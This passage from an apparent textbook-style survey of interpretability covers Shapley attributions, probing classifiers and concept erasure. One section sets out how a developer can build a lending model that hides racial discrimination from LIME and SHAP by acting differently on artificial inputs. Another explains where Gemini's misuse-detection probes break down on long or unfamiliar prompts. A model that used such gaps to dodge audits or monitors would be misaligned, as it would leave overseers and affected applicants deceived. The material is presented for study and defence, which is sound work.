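Sundararajan and Najmi add practical objections to the conditional version. They trained a linear model on ten measurements from 442 diabetes patients. The model used only three of the measurements, but the conditional version also gave nonzero scores to the other seven. Someone checking that a model ignores a forbidden characteristic could therefore wrongly conclude that the model uses it. The conditional version is also difficult to estimate from limited data. If each of a patient's measurements is unique in the data, any one of them identifies the patient,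 so whichever measurement comes first in an order gets all the credit. Averaging over all orders then gives every measurement the same score. Adding a tiny amount of noise to the data is enough to cause this.

The main argument for the conditional version is that it never runs the model on impossible inputs. In the copying example, the interventional version runs the model on (0,1), which never occurs. As a result, the models $f = x_1$ and $f = x_2$ have different interventional values, (½, 0) and (0, ½), even though they give the same output on every input that can occur. Their conditional values are both (¼, ¼). *InstaSHAP* (2025) uses the conditional version throughout because of this "off-the-manifold" problem, where the manifold is the region in which realistic data lie. It credits Frye and colleagues with highlighting the problem.

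Chen and colleagues describe a mortality model that doesn't use body mass index. The conditional version still rates the index as important because it correlates with influential inputs such as arm circumference and blood pressure. That answer is reasonable for a doctor who wants to know which measurements carry information about the prediction, but wrong for an engineer who wants to know what would change if the model received a different number. Explaining what a network does is closer to the engineer's question, so the interventional version seems the better default, as long as one checks how the model handles unrealistic combinations of inputs.

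*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) takes a third position. It sets inputs to their values, as Janzing and colleagues do, but lets the change affect other inputs as it would in the real world. In the copying example, if $x_2$ causes $x_1$, then setting $x_2$ to 1 also sets $x_1$ to 1, and the values are ¼ and ¼. If $x_1$ causes $x_2$, or something else causes both, the values are ½ and 0. The data are the same in all of these cases, so we can't use them to determine which values are correct. Kumar and colleagues argued in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) that fixing the mathematical problems of Shapley values introduces further complications, such as the need for causal reasoning. Janzing and colleagues' reply works only for questions about the program, where we know that the inputs cause the output. The term "interventional" can also mislead,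 because *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) uses it for values that follow the causal structure of the data.

Averaging over data can also give different scores to two inputs that have the same value and the same role in the function, whether or not the inputs are correlated. Let $f = x_1 + x_2$, where the inputs are independent and each is either 1 or 2. Suppose $x_1$ is 2 in 90% of cases and $x_2$ is 2 in 10%. At (2,2) the Shapley values are 0.1 and 0.9. Sundararajan and Najmi consider this a failure of symmetry. Janzing and colleagues reply that the scores explain why the output differs from its average, and the unusual value contributes more to that difference. Their reply is convincing, but it means that a low score can indicate a common value rather than a weak influence.

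### Models that exploit unrealistic inputs

A dishonest developer can exploit the impossible mixtures that explanation methods create when they perturb inputs. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), which Delaunay cites as a warning about perturbed inputs, Slack and colleagues built models that behave one way on realistic inputs and another way on these artificial ones.

Suppose a lender's model rejects real applicants because of their race, but decides by a harmless input, the number of existing accounts, whenever it detects an artificial mixture of two applicants. We explain a rejection (output 1) using an accepted applicant (output 0) as the baseline. The two applicants differ in every input, and the model detects every mixture. If the number of accounts alone would also have led to rejection for the first applicant and acceptance for the second, then $v(S)$ is 1 exactly when $S$ contains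 that input. The number of accounts gets a Shapley value of 1, and race gets 0. If the number of accounts would have led to acceptance for both, then $v(S)$ is 1 only when $S$ contains all $n$ inputs, and each input gets $1/n$. Race doesn't stand out in either case, although it decides the outcome for every real applicant.

An accurate conditional version would defeat this trick because it uses only realistic inputs, but it is much harder to compute. A simpler precaution is to compare pairs of realistic records that differ in race and as little else as possible. The same weakness can arise without dishonesty, because training does little to constrain a model's behavior on inputs unlike its training data.

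### Irrelevant inputs that receive credit

Huang and Marques-Silva raise an objection that doesn't depend on correlated data. They call an input irrelevant to a prediction if it belongs to no minimal set of inputs that guarantees the prediction. Take a model that outputs 0 only when $x_1 = 0$ and $x_2 = 1$, and suppose that all four inputs are equally likely. At (1,1) the output is 1, and $x_1 = 1$ guarantees it by itself. Knowing $x_2$ guarantees nothing and isn't needed, so $x_2$ is irrelevant in this sense. Its Shapley value is still not 0:

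$$\phi_2 = \tfrac12\big(\tfrac12 - \tfrac34\big) + \tfrac12(1 - 1) = -\tfrac18$$

The two inputs are independent here, so the interventional and conditional versions agree. The score is reasonable as an average over removals, because $x_2 = 1$ makes an output of 1 less likely when $x_1$ is unknown. But the example shows that a non-zero score doesn't necessarily mean this prediction depended on $x_2$.

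### What the impossibility theorems rule out

A loan applicant may want to know whether a slightly higher income would help. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, examine whether attributions can answer such questions about a model's behaviour near a given input. Their main theorem has four premises:

- The attribution method is complete: its scores add up to $f(x) - \mathbb{E}[f(X)]$, where $X$ follows the baseline distribution.
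- The method is linear in a specific sense: if the model is a sum of functions of one input each, every input gets the score that the method would give its function alone.
- The input $x_j$ in question is continuous and has room to vary beyond a neighbourhood of radius $\delta$ around its current value. The baseline distribution gives some probability to values in that room outside the neighbourhood.
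- The class of possible models is rich enough. For each local behaviour under consideration, it contains every function that behaves this way inside the neighbourhood and is linear in two pieces outside it. ReLU networks of moderate size satisfy this if the local behaviour is itself piecewise linear.

Now suppose a user must decide between two local behaviours, such as "the output rises with $x_j$" and "the output falls with $x_j$", from the attribution scores alone. The theorem states that every decision rule satisfies

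$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

Specificity is the probability of keeping the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability of rejecting it when the second is true, both for the worst model in the class. Deciding by coin flip reaches the same limit.

The reason is easy to see with a single input. Suppose the baseline is 0, the input is 1, and three models all have $f(0) = 0$ and $f(1) = 1$. The first rises steadily from 0 to 1. The second reaches 1 at the halfway point and stays flat. The third rises to 1.5 at the halfway point and then falls to 1. Completeness requires a score of $1 - 0 = 1$ for all three, although their slopes near the input are positive, zero and negative, respectively. The proof uses linearity to build the same kind of example for one input among many.

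Bilodeau and colleagues quote a study of cancer trials that treated eligibility criteria with Shapley values near zero as having no effect on survival. That conclusion doesn't follow, because a model can be sensitive to an input whose Shapley value is zero.

The theorem concerns the worst model, which training may rarely produce, so Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at average cases. For the simple family $f(x) = ax^n - x$, with $a$ drawn from a normal distribution, the score and the slope at $x = 1$ have opposite signs at least a quarter of the time for suitable baselines. They also trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost all tests of whether an input should rise or fall and whether the model was sensitive to it. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method clearly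 beat guessing on images. These results are good evidence that the problem also affects trained networks.

Under the theorems, attributions can still identify a linear model's behaviour, and gradients still correctly describe sufficiently small changes. Running the model repeatedly on altered inputs also works if there is a limit on how steeply its output can change, though it can take a lot of computation. In one example with ten inputs, detecting a 1% change in the output with over 90% sensitivity takes about 20,000 runs. Bilodeau and colleagues prove their result for interventional SHAP and expect a similar one for conditional SHAP, but leave that proof to future work. The result is consistent with defining a Shapley value as an average over removals, but it is a mistake to use that average to predict the effect of a small change.

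*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues that the limits are even tighter in one respect, because scores for individual inputs can fail on very simple functions with a single group of correlated inputs. It also shows that scoring groups of inputs can succeed where individual scores fail.

### Removing words from a prompt

Each way of removing a word from text also changes something else. Deleting "Rome" from "Rome is in" leaves the fragment "is in" and moves both remaining words one position earlier. A model that uses word order may respond to the fragment or the shift as well as to the missing name. Replacing "Rome" with a mask symbol keeps the positions, but a model that never saw the symbol in training has not learned to treat it as a gap.

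Replacing the word preserves grammar and position, but the score depends on the replacement. Suppose the logit difference between "Italy" and "France" is 4 with "Rome", 0 with "It" and −4 with "Paris". Then "Rome" contributes 4 compared with "It" and 8 compared with "Paris". A second language model could choose replacements that fit the context, which approximates the conditional version. But if we hide "Eiffel" in "The Eiffel Tower is in", the second model will often put it back, and the word will seem to matter little.

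Even removing the whole input doesn't produce a neutral state. Naudot and colleagues point out that an empty string is still a valid input for a language model, so they measure contributions relative to the model's answer to an empty prompt.

Delaunay compared deletion with masking on a small decision model. The table shows comprehensiveness, the drop in probability when the highest-scoring words are removed, for two tasks with three possible answers each: deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and sorting artificial medical notes by urgency.

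| Task | Ranking of words | Words deleted | Words masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs | LIME | 0.663 | 0.577 |
| Sentence pairs | KernelSHAP | 0.658 | 0.584 |
| Sentence pairs | Random | 0.195 | 0.297 |
| Medical notes | LIME | 0.464 | 0.406 |
| Medical notes | KernelSHAP | 0.453 | 0.426 |
| Medical notes | Random | 0.056 | 0.111 |

LIME scores better than KernelSHAP on both tasks when words are deleted and worse when they are masked, so the form of removal can change which method looks more faithful. But the differences are at most 0.02, and LIME stayed ahead either way on yes-or-no versions of the same tasks. The comparison also ranks methods, so it doesn't show how much the importance ranking of words within one explanation changes. The random rows are more informative. Masking randomly chosen words lowered the model's confidence about one and a half times as much as deleting them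 on the sentence pairs, and about twice as much on the medical notes. The mask symbol probably disturbs the model by itself, which would make unimportant words look important.

Madsen and colleagues propose to solve this in training. Their model, Steerling-8B, learns to restore randomly masked words, so it is used to treating a masked position as missing information. This should remove the disturbance, but masking still isn't a neutral choice of value function. A model that has learned this task perfectly responds to a masked word by averaging over the words that could plausibly stand there, given the visible ones. This is the conditional value function, under which a word can receive credit merely because it helps the model predict another word that matters.

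## Probes: what can be read from an activation

Probing starts from a property that interests the researcher and does not use the network's output, whereas LRP and Shapley values divide that output among the inputs.

### Training a probe

Suppose we want to know whether layer 10 of a language model separates singular from plural nouns. We collect a few thousand sentences, label the noun in each as singular (0) or plural (1), and run the model on each sentence. From each run we keep one vector, the activation $h_i$ at layer 10 and the noun's position. We then fit a classifier to most of these vectors and their labels, and measure its accuracy on the rest. We train only the classifier and leave the model's weights unchanged.

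The usual classifier for a yes-or-no label $y_i$ is logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the activation's entries into a probability:

$$p_i = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h_i + b)}}$$

Training chooses $w$ and $b$ to minimise

$$-\frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \big[ y_i \log p_i + (1 - y_i) \log (1 - p_i) \big] + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2$$

The first term is large when the probe is confidently wrong, and the second discourages large weights. If the property is a number, ridge regression does the same job with squared errors:

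$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} (y_i - w \cdot h_i - b)^2 + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2$$

For example, *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) uses 12,000 additions of the form "a+b=". It trains ridge probes, with the penalty set to 0.01, on 9,000 of them and uses the other 3,000 to test whether the probes can read properties such as the sum's last digit from the activation just before the answer. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Structure-Aware Numerical Reasoning in LLaMA 3.1 8B* (2026) uses no penalty and fits 4,096 weights to 4,500 examples. With so few examples per weight, the probe partly fits noise, and its held-out accuracy may understate what the activation contains.

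Held-out examples can also overstate what a probe has learned if they share words with the training examples. Cao, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models*, describe a 2020 experiment by Ravichander and colleagues, whose probe judged whether one word names a category that includes another, as "animal" includes "dog". Its accuracy was above 0.90 when one word of the pair had appeared in training, but below 0.60, close to chance, when both words were new, because the probe had mostly learned facts about particular words.

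*Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced the linear classifier probe. "Diagnostic classifier" can cover any model fitted to frozen activations to test what can be read from them, including small neural networks with one or two hidden layers (MLP probes). Many researchers use the two terms interchangeably, and the difference between linear and nonlinear probes matters more than which term is used.

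### "Exactly one" in a network that computes "or"

The toy network from the first section shows why. Its output $y = h_1 - h_2$ is 1 when at least one input is on. Suppose we probe for a different property, whether exactly one input is on:

| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Exactly one on | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | $h_1 - 2h_2$ | $y$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
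| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

No linear probe can read this property from the inputs or from the first layer, which copies them. For any linear score $s = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2 + b$,

$$s(0,0) + s(1,1) = s(1,0) + s(0,1)$$

The property would require both scores on the left to be negative and both on the right to be positive, which is impossible. Logistic regression assigns each of the four cases a probability of ½. In the second layer, the weighted sum $h_1 - 2h_2$ gives the right answer for all four.

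So the second layer makes this property easy to read by rearranging the information. But this doesn't show that the network computes "exactly one". The network needs $h_2$ to subtract the surplus when both inputs are on, and the readable property is a by-product. Testing whether a network uses what a probe can read requires an intervention.

If we replace the linear probe with one that has two hidden ReLU units, the new probe can compute $h_1$ and $h_2$ from the first layer's copies of the inputs alone and score 100%. The probe is then doing the second layer's computation, so its accuracy is no evidence that the first layer did any of it.

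### Control tasks

In a large model we can't tell from the accuracy alone whether the layer or the probe did the work. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a comparison. They took the standard task of predicting each word's part of speech from 45 possible tags, and built a control task by giving every word in the vocabulary a random tag. "Dog" might always count as an adverb, whatever the sentence. Nothing in the language predicts these tags, so a probe can only succeed by identifying each word and memorising its tag. They called the difference selectivity:

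$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

These are their results for the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018:

| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large MLP gains 0.1 points on the real task and over 20 on the meaningless one. Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. The linear probe is slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer (96.6) than on its first, but more selective (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe may be more accurate on the first layer because word identity is easier to read there.

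One objection is that control accuracy depends on the activations as well as the probe. Activations contain the identity of the word, but it is easier to read from some than from others. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), for example, the prompt-based probe scored 74.48% on random tags, which made it look like the least selective method tested, although other tests in the paper suggested the opposite. Selectivity is therefore more useful as a warning about a particular result than as a way to rank probes.

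Probe controls are still in use, and the better recent ones are designed to test for a specific shortcut. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict which activations from a model's written reasoning succeed when patched into another run. Activations from early positions succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position. The control shuffles labels only among activations at the same position, which preserves the link between position and success but removes any other link between activations and labels. Performance is measured by AUROC, the chance that the probe ranks a random success above a random failure. The real probes beat the controls by an average of 0.284 for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, and all 50 did better than their control.

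### Counting bits instead of errors

Accuracy also ignores how hard the probe had to work. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, recast probing as a problem of sending labels. Two people both have the activations, but only one has the labels and must send them in as few bits as possible. If they share a probe, the cost is

$$-\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log_2 p(y_i \mid h_i)$$

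A label takes one bit to encode if the probe gives it a probability of ½, and about 0.014 bits if the probe gives it 0.99. But the receiver doesn't have the trained probe, so the full description length must also include the bits needed to send the probe.

Voita and Titov measure this in two ways. The variational code sends the probe's weights, at a precision that depends on how much each one matters:

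$$L^{\text{var}} = \mathrm{KL}(\beta \,\|\, \alpha) + \mathbb{E}_{\beta}[C]$$

Here $\alpha$ is a distribution over weights agreed in advance, $\beta$ is the distribution after training, and $\mathbb{E}_{\beta}[C]$ is the cost of the labels in the formula above, averaged over probes drawn from $\beta$. The KL term measures how far training had to move from one to the other, in bits. The online code never sends the weights. The first $t_1$ labels, with $K$ possible values each, go uncompressed. Both sides train the same probe on them, use it to compress the next block, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue:

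$$L^{\text{online}} = t_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \log_2 p_{\theta_i}\big(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}} \mid h_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\big)$$

A probe that learns from few examples gets a short code. The two methods gave similar results.

The clearest example is ELMo's layer 0, which represents each word without its context. An MLP probe reached 93.7% accuracy on parts of speech and 96.3% on the random control tags, so its selectivity was negative. The variational code took 163 kilobits for the real tags and 267 for the random ones. After training pruned unneeded units, the probe's two hidden layers kept 33 and 49 units for the real task, and 214 and 137 for the control. Across ten probe designs, ranking the two tasks by accuracy gave the wrong order eight times, while ranking them by description length never did.

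Description length also separates trained networks from random ones, while accuracy barely does. A part-of-speech probe on ELMo's layer 1 scored 97.8% with trained weights and 95.7% with random weights above layer 0, but the variational code grew from 209 to 273 kilobits. High accuracies from random networks are common enough that a probing result needs a random-network baseline, and often a second baseline that uses only the raw input. *The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization* (2026) probed a model with base-8 inputs for each number's remainder after division by 8. The probe was perfect on the trained model, on an untrained one and on the digits alone, because the remainder is the last digit in base 8.

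### Can processing add information?

A more radical criticism came from Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*. If the aim is to find out how much information a representation $R$ carries about a property $T$, they argued, then the right quantity is the mutual information

$$I(T; R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R)$$

where $H(T)$ is the uncertainty about the property and $H(T \mid R)$ is what remains once $R$ is known. A probe $q$ can only give a lower bound:

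$$I(T; R) \geq H(T) - H_q(T \mid R)$$

with $H_q$ the probe's average loss on the labels. The better the probe, the tighter the bound, so one should always use the best probe available, however complex. On this view, "the layer encodes it" and "the probe learned it" are not alternatives.

The argument then turns against probing as a whole. The data-processing inequality says that no function of a sentence $S$ can contain more information about $T$ than the sentence does. If two different sentences never produce the same activations, one could also recover the sentence from BERT's vectors, which gives

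$$I(T; S) \geq I(T; \mathrm{BERT}(S)) \geq I\big(T; \mathrm{BERT}^{-1}(\mathrm{BERT}(S))\big) = I(T; S)$$

BERT's vectors contain exactly as much information about syntax as the raw text. The same is true of the vectors from almost any other network, trained or not, so we would learn about language from a perfect probe but nothing about the model.

In experiments on eleven languages, multilingual BERT yielded at most 12% more information about grammatical relations than fastText, which gives each word a fixed vector regardless of context. For parts of speech, it did better than fastText in only five languages. In the other six, the estimated gain was slightly negative, which should be impossible in theory. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) explains that such an estimate is the difference between two probes' losses and is reliable only if both probes fit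 their data about equally well.

The toy network shows what the argument leaves out. With the four inputs equally likely, "exactly one" carries one bit of uncertainty, and both the inputs and the second layer resolve it completely, so the mutual information is one bit in each. A linear probe gets nothing from the first and everything from the second. Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, describe a measure due to Xu and colleagues that captures this difference. It replaces the ideal reader with the best one in a limited family $\mathcal{V}$:

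$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(R \to T) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(T) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(T \mid R)$$

If $\mathcal{V}$ contains only logistic regression probes, the usable information is 0 bits at the toy network's inputs and 1 bit at its second layer, so processing has added usable information. If $\mathcal{V}$ also includes probes with two hidden ReLU units, the usable information is 1 bit at both.

Pimentel and Cotterell's own measure also limits the data. It compares the loss of a probe trained on $N$ examples $d_N$ with and without access to $R$:

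$$I_\theta(R \to T \mid d_N) = H_\theta(T \mid d_N) - H_\theta(T \mid R, d_N)$$

This can be negative. With very few examples, access to BERT's long vectors made predictions worse, because the probe overfitted.

Pimentel and colleagues had already conceded in 2020 that most researchers probably cared about ease of extraction, and I think the reply succeeds. The later layers of a network are also limited in what they can compute from an activation, so it matters whether a simple function can extract a property. But ease depends on the family of probes and the amount of data, so a claim that a layer "encodes" something is incomplete unless it specifies both.

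### Grammaticality in 25 models

Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, chose about the weakest probe possible. The mass-mean probe subtracts the average activation of one class from that of the other and uses the difference as its direction:

$$\theta = \mu_1 - \mu_0, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\theta \cdot h}}$$

The researchers fitted the probe to 1,600 grammatical and ungrammatical sentences from the linguistics literature, using centred activations from the last hidden layer at the final punctuation mark. They then tested it on 67 sets of new sentences, each covering one kind of contrast, such as "these dogs like" and "these dogs likes". The 25 models had between 14 million and 14 billion parameters.

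A probe succeeded on a set if it was significantly more accurate than probes fitted to shuffled labels, by at least five percentage points. Probes succeeded on 13.4% of the sets for Pythia-14m, the smallest model, and on 94.0% for Qwen3-14B. A probe can meet this low threshold with 56% accuracy, so these percentages show how widespread the signal is, not how accurate the probes are.

Grammatical sentences are usually also more probable, so the probe might have been detecting probability instead. Li and Kim therefore refitted it on improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones. Average accuracy fell by at most 3.2 points in any model, which is strong evidence against that explanation. Grammaticality was less clearly separate from other properties. Probes fitted on one grammatical contrast succeeded on 55.9% of tests with grammatical contrasts, but also on 11.2% of tests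 with properties such as plausibility and truth. Li and Kim conclude that the direction mixes grammaticality with general acceptability, and that grammaticality dominates.

A probe this weak can also miss information that the activations contain. In the toy network's second layer, the average of $(h_1, h_2, h_3)$ is (1, 0, ½) when exactly one input is on and (1, ½, ½) otherwise. The mass-mean direction therefore gives $h_1$ no weight, and the probe misclassifies the input (0,0), although logistic regression separates all four cases.

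### From layer to layer

Fitting the same probe at every layer shows where a property becomes readable. The 2016 paper that introduced linear probes found that classes became steadily easier to separate with depth, and attributed this to training, which forces them to be separable at the last layer. Properties that the network wasn't trained to output can follow other patterns.

Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026), in *Character Information in Language Models*, probed 16 models for facts about spelling, such as a word's last letter. They trained logistic regression probes at 12 depths, tested them only on words absent from the training set, and used separate data for choosing the layer and for scoring. When the sentence contained no question about the word, probes could read the last letter from the word's own tokens in every model. About 70% of the signal for such letter properties was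 present in the token embedding, before any layer had run. When the models were prompted for the last letter, the signal at the answer position rose in two phases. The first rise, at about 10% of the network's depth, was similar in all models, while the second, in the later half, was much stronger in larger models.

Their baselines changed several conclusions. A probe for how often a letter occurs in a word seemed to work until they compared it with predictors that used only simple properties of the word, such as its length. A letter can occur three times only in a fairly long word, so length reveals much of the answer. The probe beat these predictors in only 2 of 16 models. After the examples were rebuilt to remove such shortcuts, the probe beat the predictors in 14.

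*The Shape of Addition* (2026) compares probes with the logit lens on addition in Qwen3-4B. The logit lens applies the model's final output matrix to an earlier activation. Probes recover the sums and carries with over 80% accuracy from about layer 24, but the logit lens finds little before layer 30. So for about six layers, the activations contain the result in a form that the output matrix can't decode.

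Such a profile may not show the history of a computation. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026) decoded 1,445 of 1,620 candidate cases in arithmetic, but the directions for different quantities overlapped heavily, partly because related quantities depend on the same digits. A probe for a sum may therefore be detecting the numbers that were added rather than the sum itself.

A probe's failure is also ambiguous. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026) tested whether the last token of a maths question carries a digit copied from the question. A standard probe read the digit with an accuracy of only 0.12 to 0.27. The researchers then made ten copies of each question that differed only in that digit, and subtracted the ten copies' average activation from each to remove what they shared. A probe trained on the remainder reached 0.79 to 0.88 on question templates not used in its training. The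 original activations therefore contained the digit, but larger differences between questions had hidden it.

### When the probe beats the model's answer

A probe sometimes gives the right answer where the model gives the wrong one. Ding and Zhang (2026), in *Causal Tongue-Tie*, asked eight models 80 yes-or-no questions about invented worlds, such as one where smoking prevents lung cancer. Logistic probes recovered the answer implied by the prompt at least 96.9% of the time, while the models' answers were right 35% to 52.5% of the time. Probes trained on shuffled labels scored 30 to 36 points lower.

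A model can answer wrongly even when its output scores still hold enough information to recover the correct label. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) gives a simple example. Let the correct label $Z$ be 0 or 1, let the final activation equal $Z$, and let the model's scores for the two labels be 0 and $Z - 2$. The second score is always lower, so the model always answers 0. A probe on the activation is always right, but the second score also reveals the correct label, so the error comes entirely from picking the higher score. Acharya and colleagues also point out that comparing the probe with the model is unfair in their own experiments, because the probe learned from hundreds of labelled examples and the model saw three at most.

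### Detectors

These doubts about interpretation matter little if the aim is to detect something, because a detector needs only a correlation that holds wherever people use it. In the toy network, $h_1 - 2h_2$ detects "exactly one" perfectly, even though the network doesn't output that property and detecting it doesn't explain why $y$ is 1. Probes also require little extra computation, since the model has to compute the activations anyway.

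At Google DeepMind, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) developed probes that flag attempts to misuse Gemini for cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* reports that their findings informed the misuse probes now running in user-facing versions of the model. Their main difficulty was that probes fail when real inputs differ from the training data, especially when they are much longer.

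This can happen without warning in the toy network. Suppose the training data never include (1,1). Then $h_2$ is always 0, so the probe learns to rely mainly on $h_1$. It classifies every held-out example of the same kind correctly. But at (1,1), $h_1$ is 2, and the probe predicts "exactly one" more confidently than it did on any training example.

Long prompts are also a problem for a probe that scores every token, because it has to combine the scores into one. Suppose 50 tokens of a prompt are harmful and score 1, and the rest score 0. The average is 0.5 in a prompt of 100 tokens and 0.005 in one of 10,000. Taking the highest score instead avoids this dilution but causes more false alarms on long prompts. If each harmless token has a 1 in 10,000 chance of setting off the alarm, independently of the others, the chance of a false alarm is 1% for a harmless prompt of 100 tokens and 63% for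 one of 10,000.

Kramár and colleagues designed new probe architectures that handle long inputs, but found that broad generalisation also required more varied training data. They got the best accuracy for the compute used by pairing probes with a language model prompted to act as a classifier. Such a pairing is attractive when attacks are rare. If 100 of a million requests are attacks, a probe that catches 90% of them with a false-alarm rate of 1% flags about 10,000 harmless requests along with 90 attacks. That is far too many harmless requests to block, but a slower and more accurate classifier needs to check only the flagged requests, about 1% of the traffic.

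## Information that is present but not used

In the toy network, unit $h_3$ holds a copy of $x_2$. This makes $x_2$ decodable at $h_3$, meaning that a probe can predict it from the activation, and here the probe does so perfectly. But the network doesn't use this copy, because changing $h_3$ never changes the output. A network uses a piece of information if changing it inside the network changes the output in the way you would expect from what the information means.

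The network does use $x_2$ elsewhere, because $h_1$ and $h_2$ also depend on it. A claim that a model uses some information is therefore incomplete unless it includes a location.

### Weights and patterns

Suppose we fit a least-squares probe for $x_2$ to the whole second layer, with the four inputs equally likely. Its weights on $(h_1, h_2, h_3)$ are $(0, 0, 1)$ because $h_3$ alone predicts $x_2$ perfectly, even though $h_3$ is the one unit that the network does not use.

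Brain researchers have the same problem when they decode mental states from recordings. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2014) distinguishes a decoder's weights, which combine the measurements to recover a signal, from the signal's activation pattern, which is how the signal shows up in the measurements. Suppose one sensor records a signal plus noise and another records only the same noise. The best decoder subtracts the second from the first, so its weights are $(1, -1)$. The activation pattern is $(1, 0)$, because the second sensor contains no signal.

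For a single decoded signal $s = w \cdot h$, one can calculate the pattern $a$ from the weights $w$:

$$a = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(h)\, w}{\mathrm{Var}(s)}$$

In the toy network this gives $(1, \tfrac12, 1)$, so turning $x_2$ on raises $h_1$ and $h_3$ by 1 and $h_2$ by ½ on average.

A probe's weights and its pattern also differ widely in language models. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* compared them for 150 probes. Their cosine similarity was only 0.30 in LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.23 in Qwen 2.5 7B. The pattern was almost identical to the difference between the two classes' average activations, with a median cosine similarity of 0.99.

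A pattern better describes where a signal appears, but it also doesn't show whether the network uses that signal. In the toy network, $h_1$ and $h_3$ both have a pattern value of 1, but only $h_1$ affects the output. *Causal interpretation rules for encoding and decoding models in neuroimaging* (2015) shows that a decoder can also miss causes. If one brain area drives a second, and only the second directly drives a response, a decoder that sees both areas can predict the response without using the first, even though the first is also a cause.

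### Erasing a property

One way to test use is to delete a property from the activations and see whether the model gets worse at its task. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this with an algorithm called iterative null-space projection (INLP):

1. Train a linear classifier, with weight matrix $W_i$, to predict the property from the activations.
2. Compute the projection $P_i = I - W_i^+ W_i$, where $W_i^+$ is the pseudoinverse of $W_i$. Since $W_i P_i = 0$, the projection deletes everything that this classifier reads.
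3. Replace every activation $h$ with $P_i h$.
4. Train a new classifier on the result and repeat, until the newest one is within a percentage point of always guessing the commonest label.
5. Feed the final activations to the rest of the network and compare its predictions with the original ones.

The repetition is necessary because a property is usually encoded in many directions, and each classifier finds only some of them. Elazar and colleagues added two controls. In one, they delete the same number of random directions, since any deletion may harm the model. In the other, they give the deleted labels back to the model and retrain its output layer. If performance doesn't recover, the deletion removed more than the property.

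When BERT had to name the word at each position with the words visible, it was right 94.1% of the time. Erasing information about coarse parts of speech, such as noun and verb, lowered this to 61.9%, while deleting equally many random directions lowered it only to 89.7%. The errors BERT made when guessing hidden words were also consistent with the loss of this information, since it often replaced function words with content words, such as "and" with "rotate".

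A probe of BERT's last layer identified the start of a phrase with 85.1% accuracy, compared with 59.3% for always guessing the most common label, but erasing this information slightly improved word prediction. So the last layer contained information that the output step didn't use. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may have used it in earlier layers.

### What else the erasure removes

The evidence is much weaker for properties with many labels. Erasing grammatical dependency roles removed 738 of BERT's 768 directions. Accuracy fell to 7.1%, but deleting random directions also lowered it to 12.3%.

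In the toy network, the first round of INLP with least-squares probes deletes $h_3$, which has no effect on the output. The second round deletes $h_1$ because it still correlates with $x_2$, even though it depends just as much on $x_1$. The third round deletes $h_2$, which leaves nothing of the layer. Deleting three random directions would do the same damage, so comparing INLP with this control gives no evidence that the network uses $x_2$, even though it does.

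Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) prove in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that the damage can begin in the first round. They consider activations with separate features for the property and for the model's task. Even if the property's own features predict it perfectly, a probe trained to maximise its margin will also use task features that correlate with the property in the hardest examples.

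Suppose the activation has a task feature $z_m$ and a property feature $z_p$, and the probe's direction is $(0.6, 0.8)$ instead of $(0, 1)$. Projecting that direction out changes the task feature to

$$z_m' = 0.64\, z_m - 0.48\, z_p$$

A classifier that previously used only $z_m$ now depends on the property too. At $z_m = 0.5$ and $z_p = 1$, its input changes from 0.5 to −0.16, which can reverse its decision. In amnesic probing, the loss of accuracy would then count as evidence that the classifier had used the property. The random control doesn't remove this problem, because random directions are less likely to affect the features that matter for the task.

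### Erasing less

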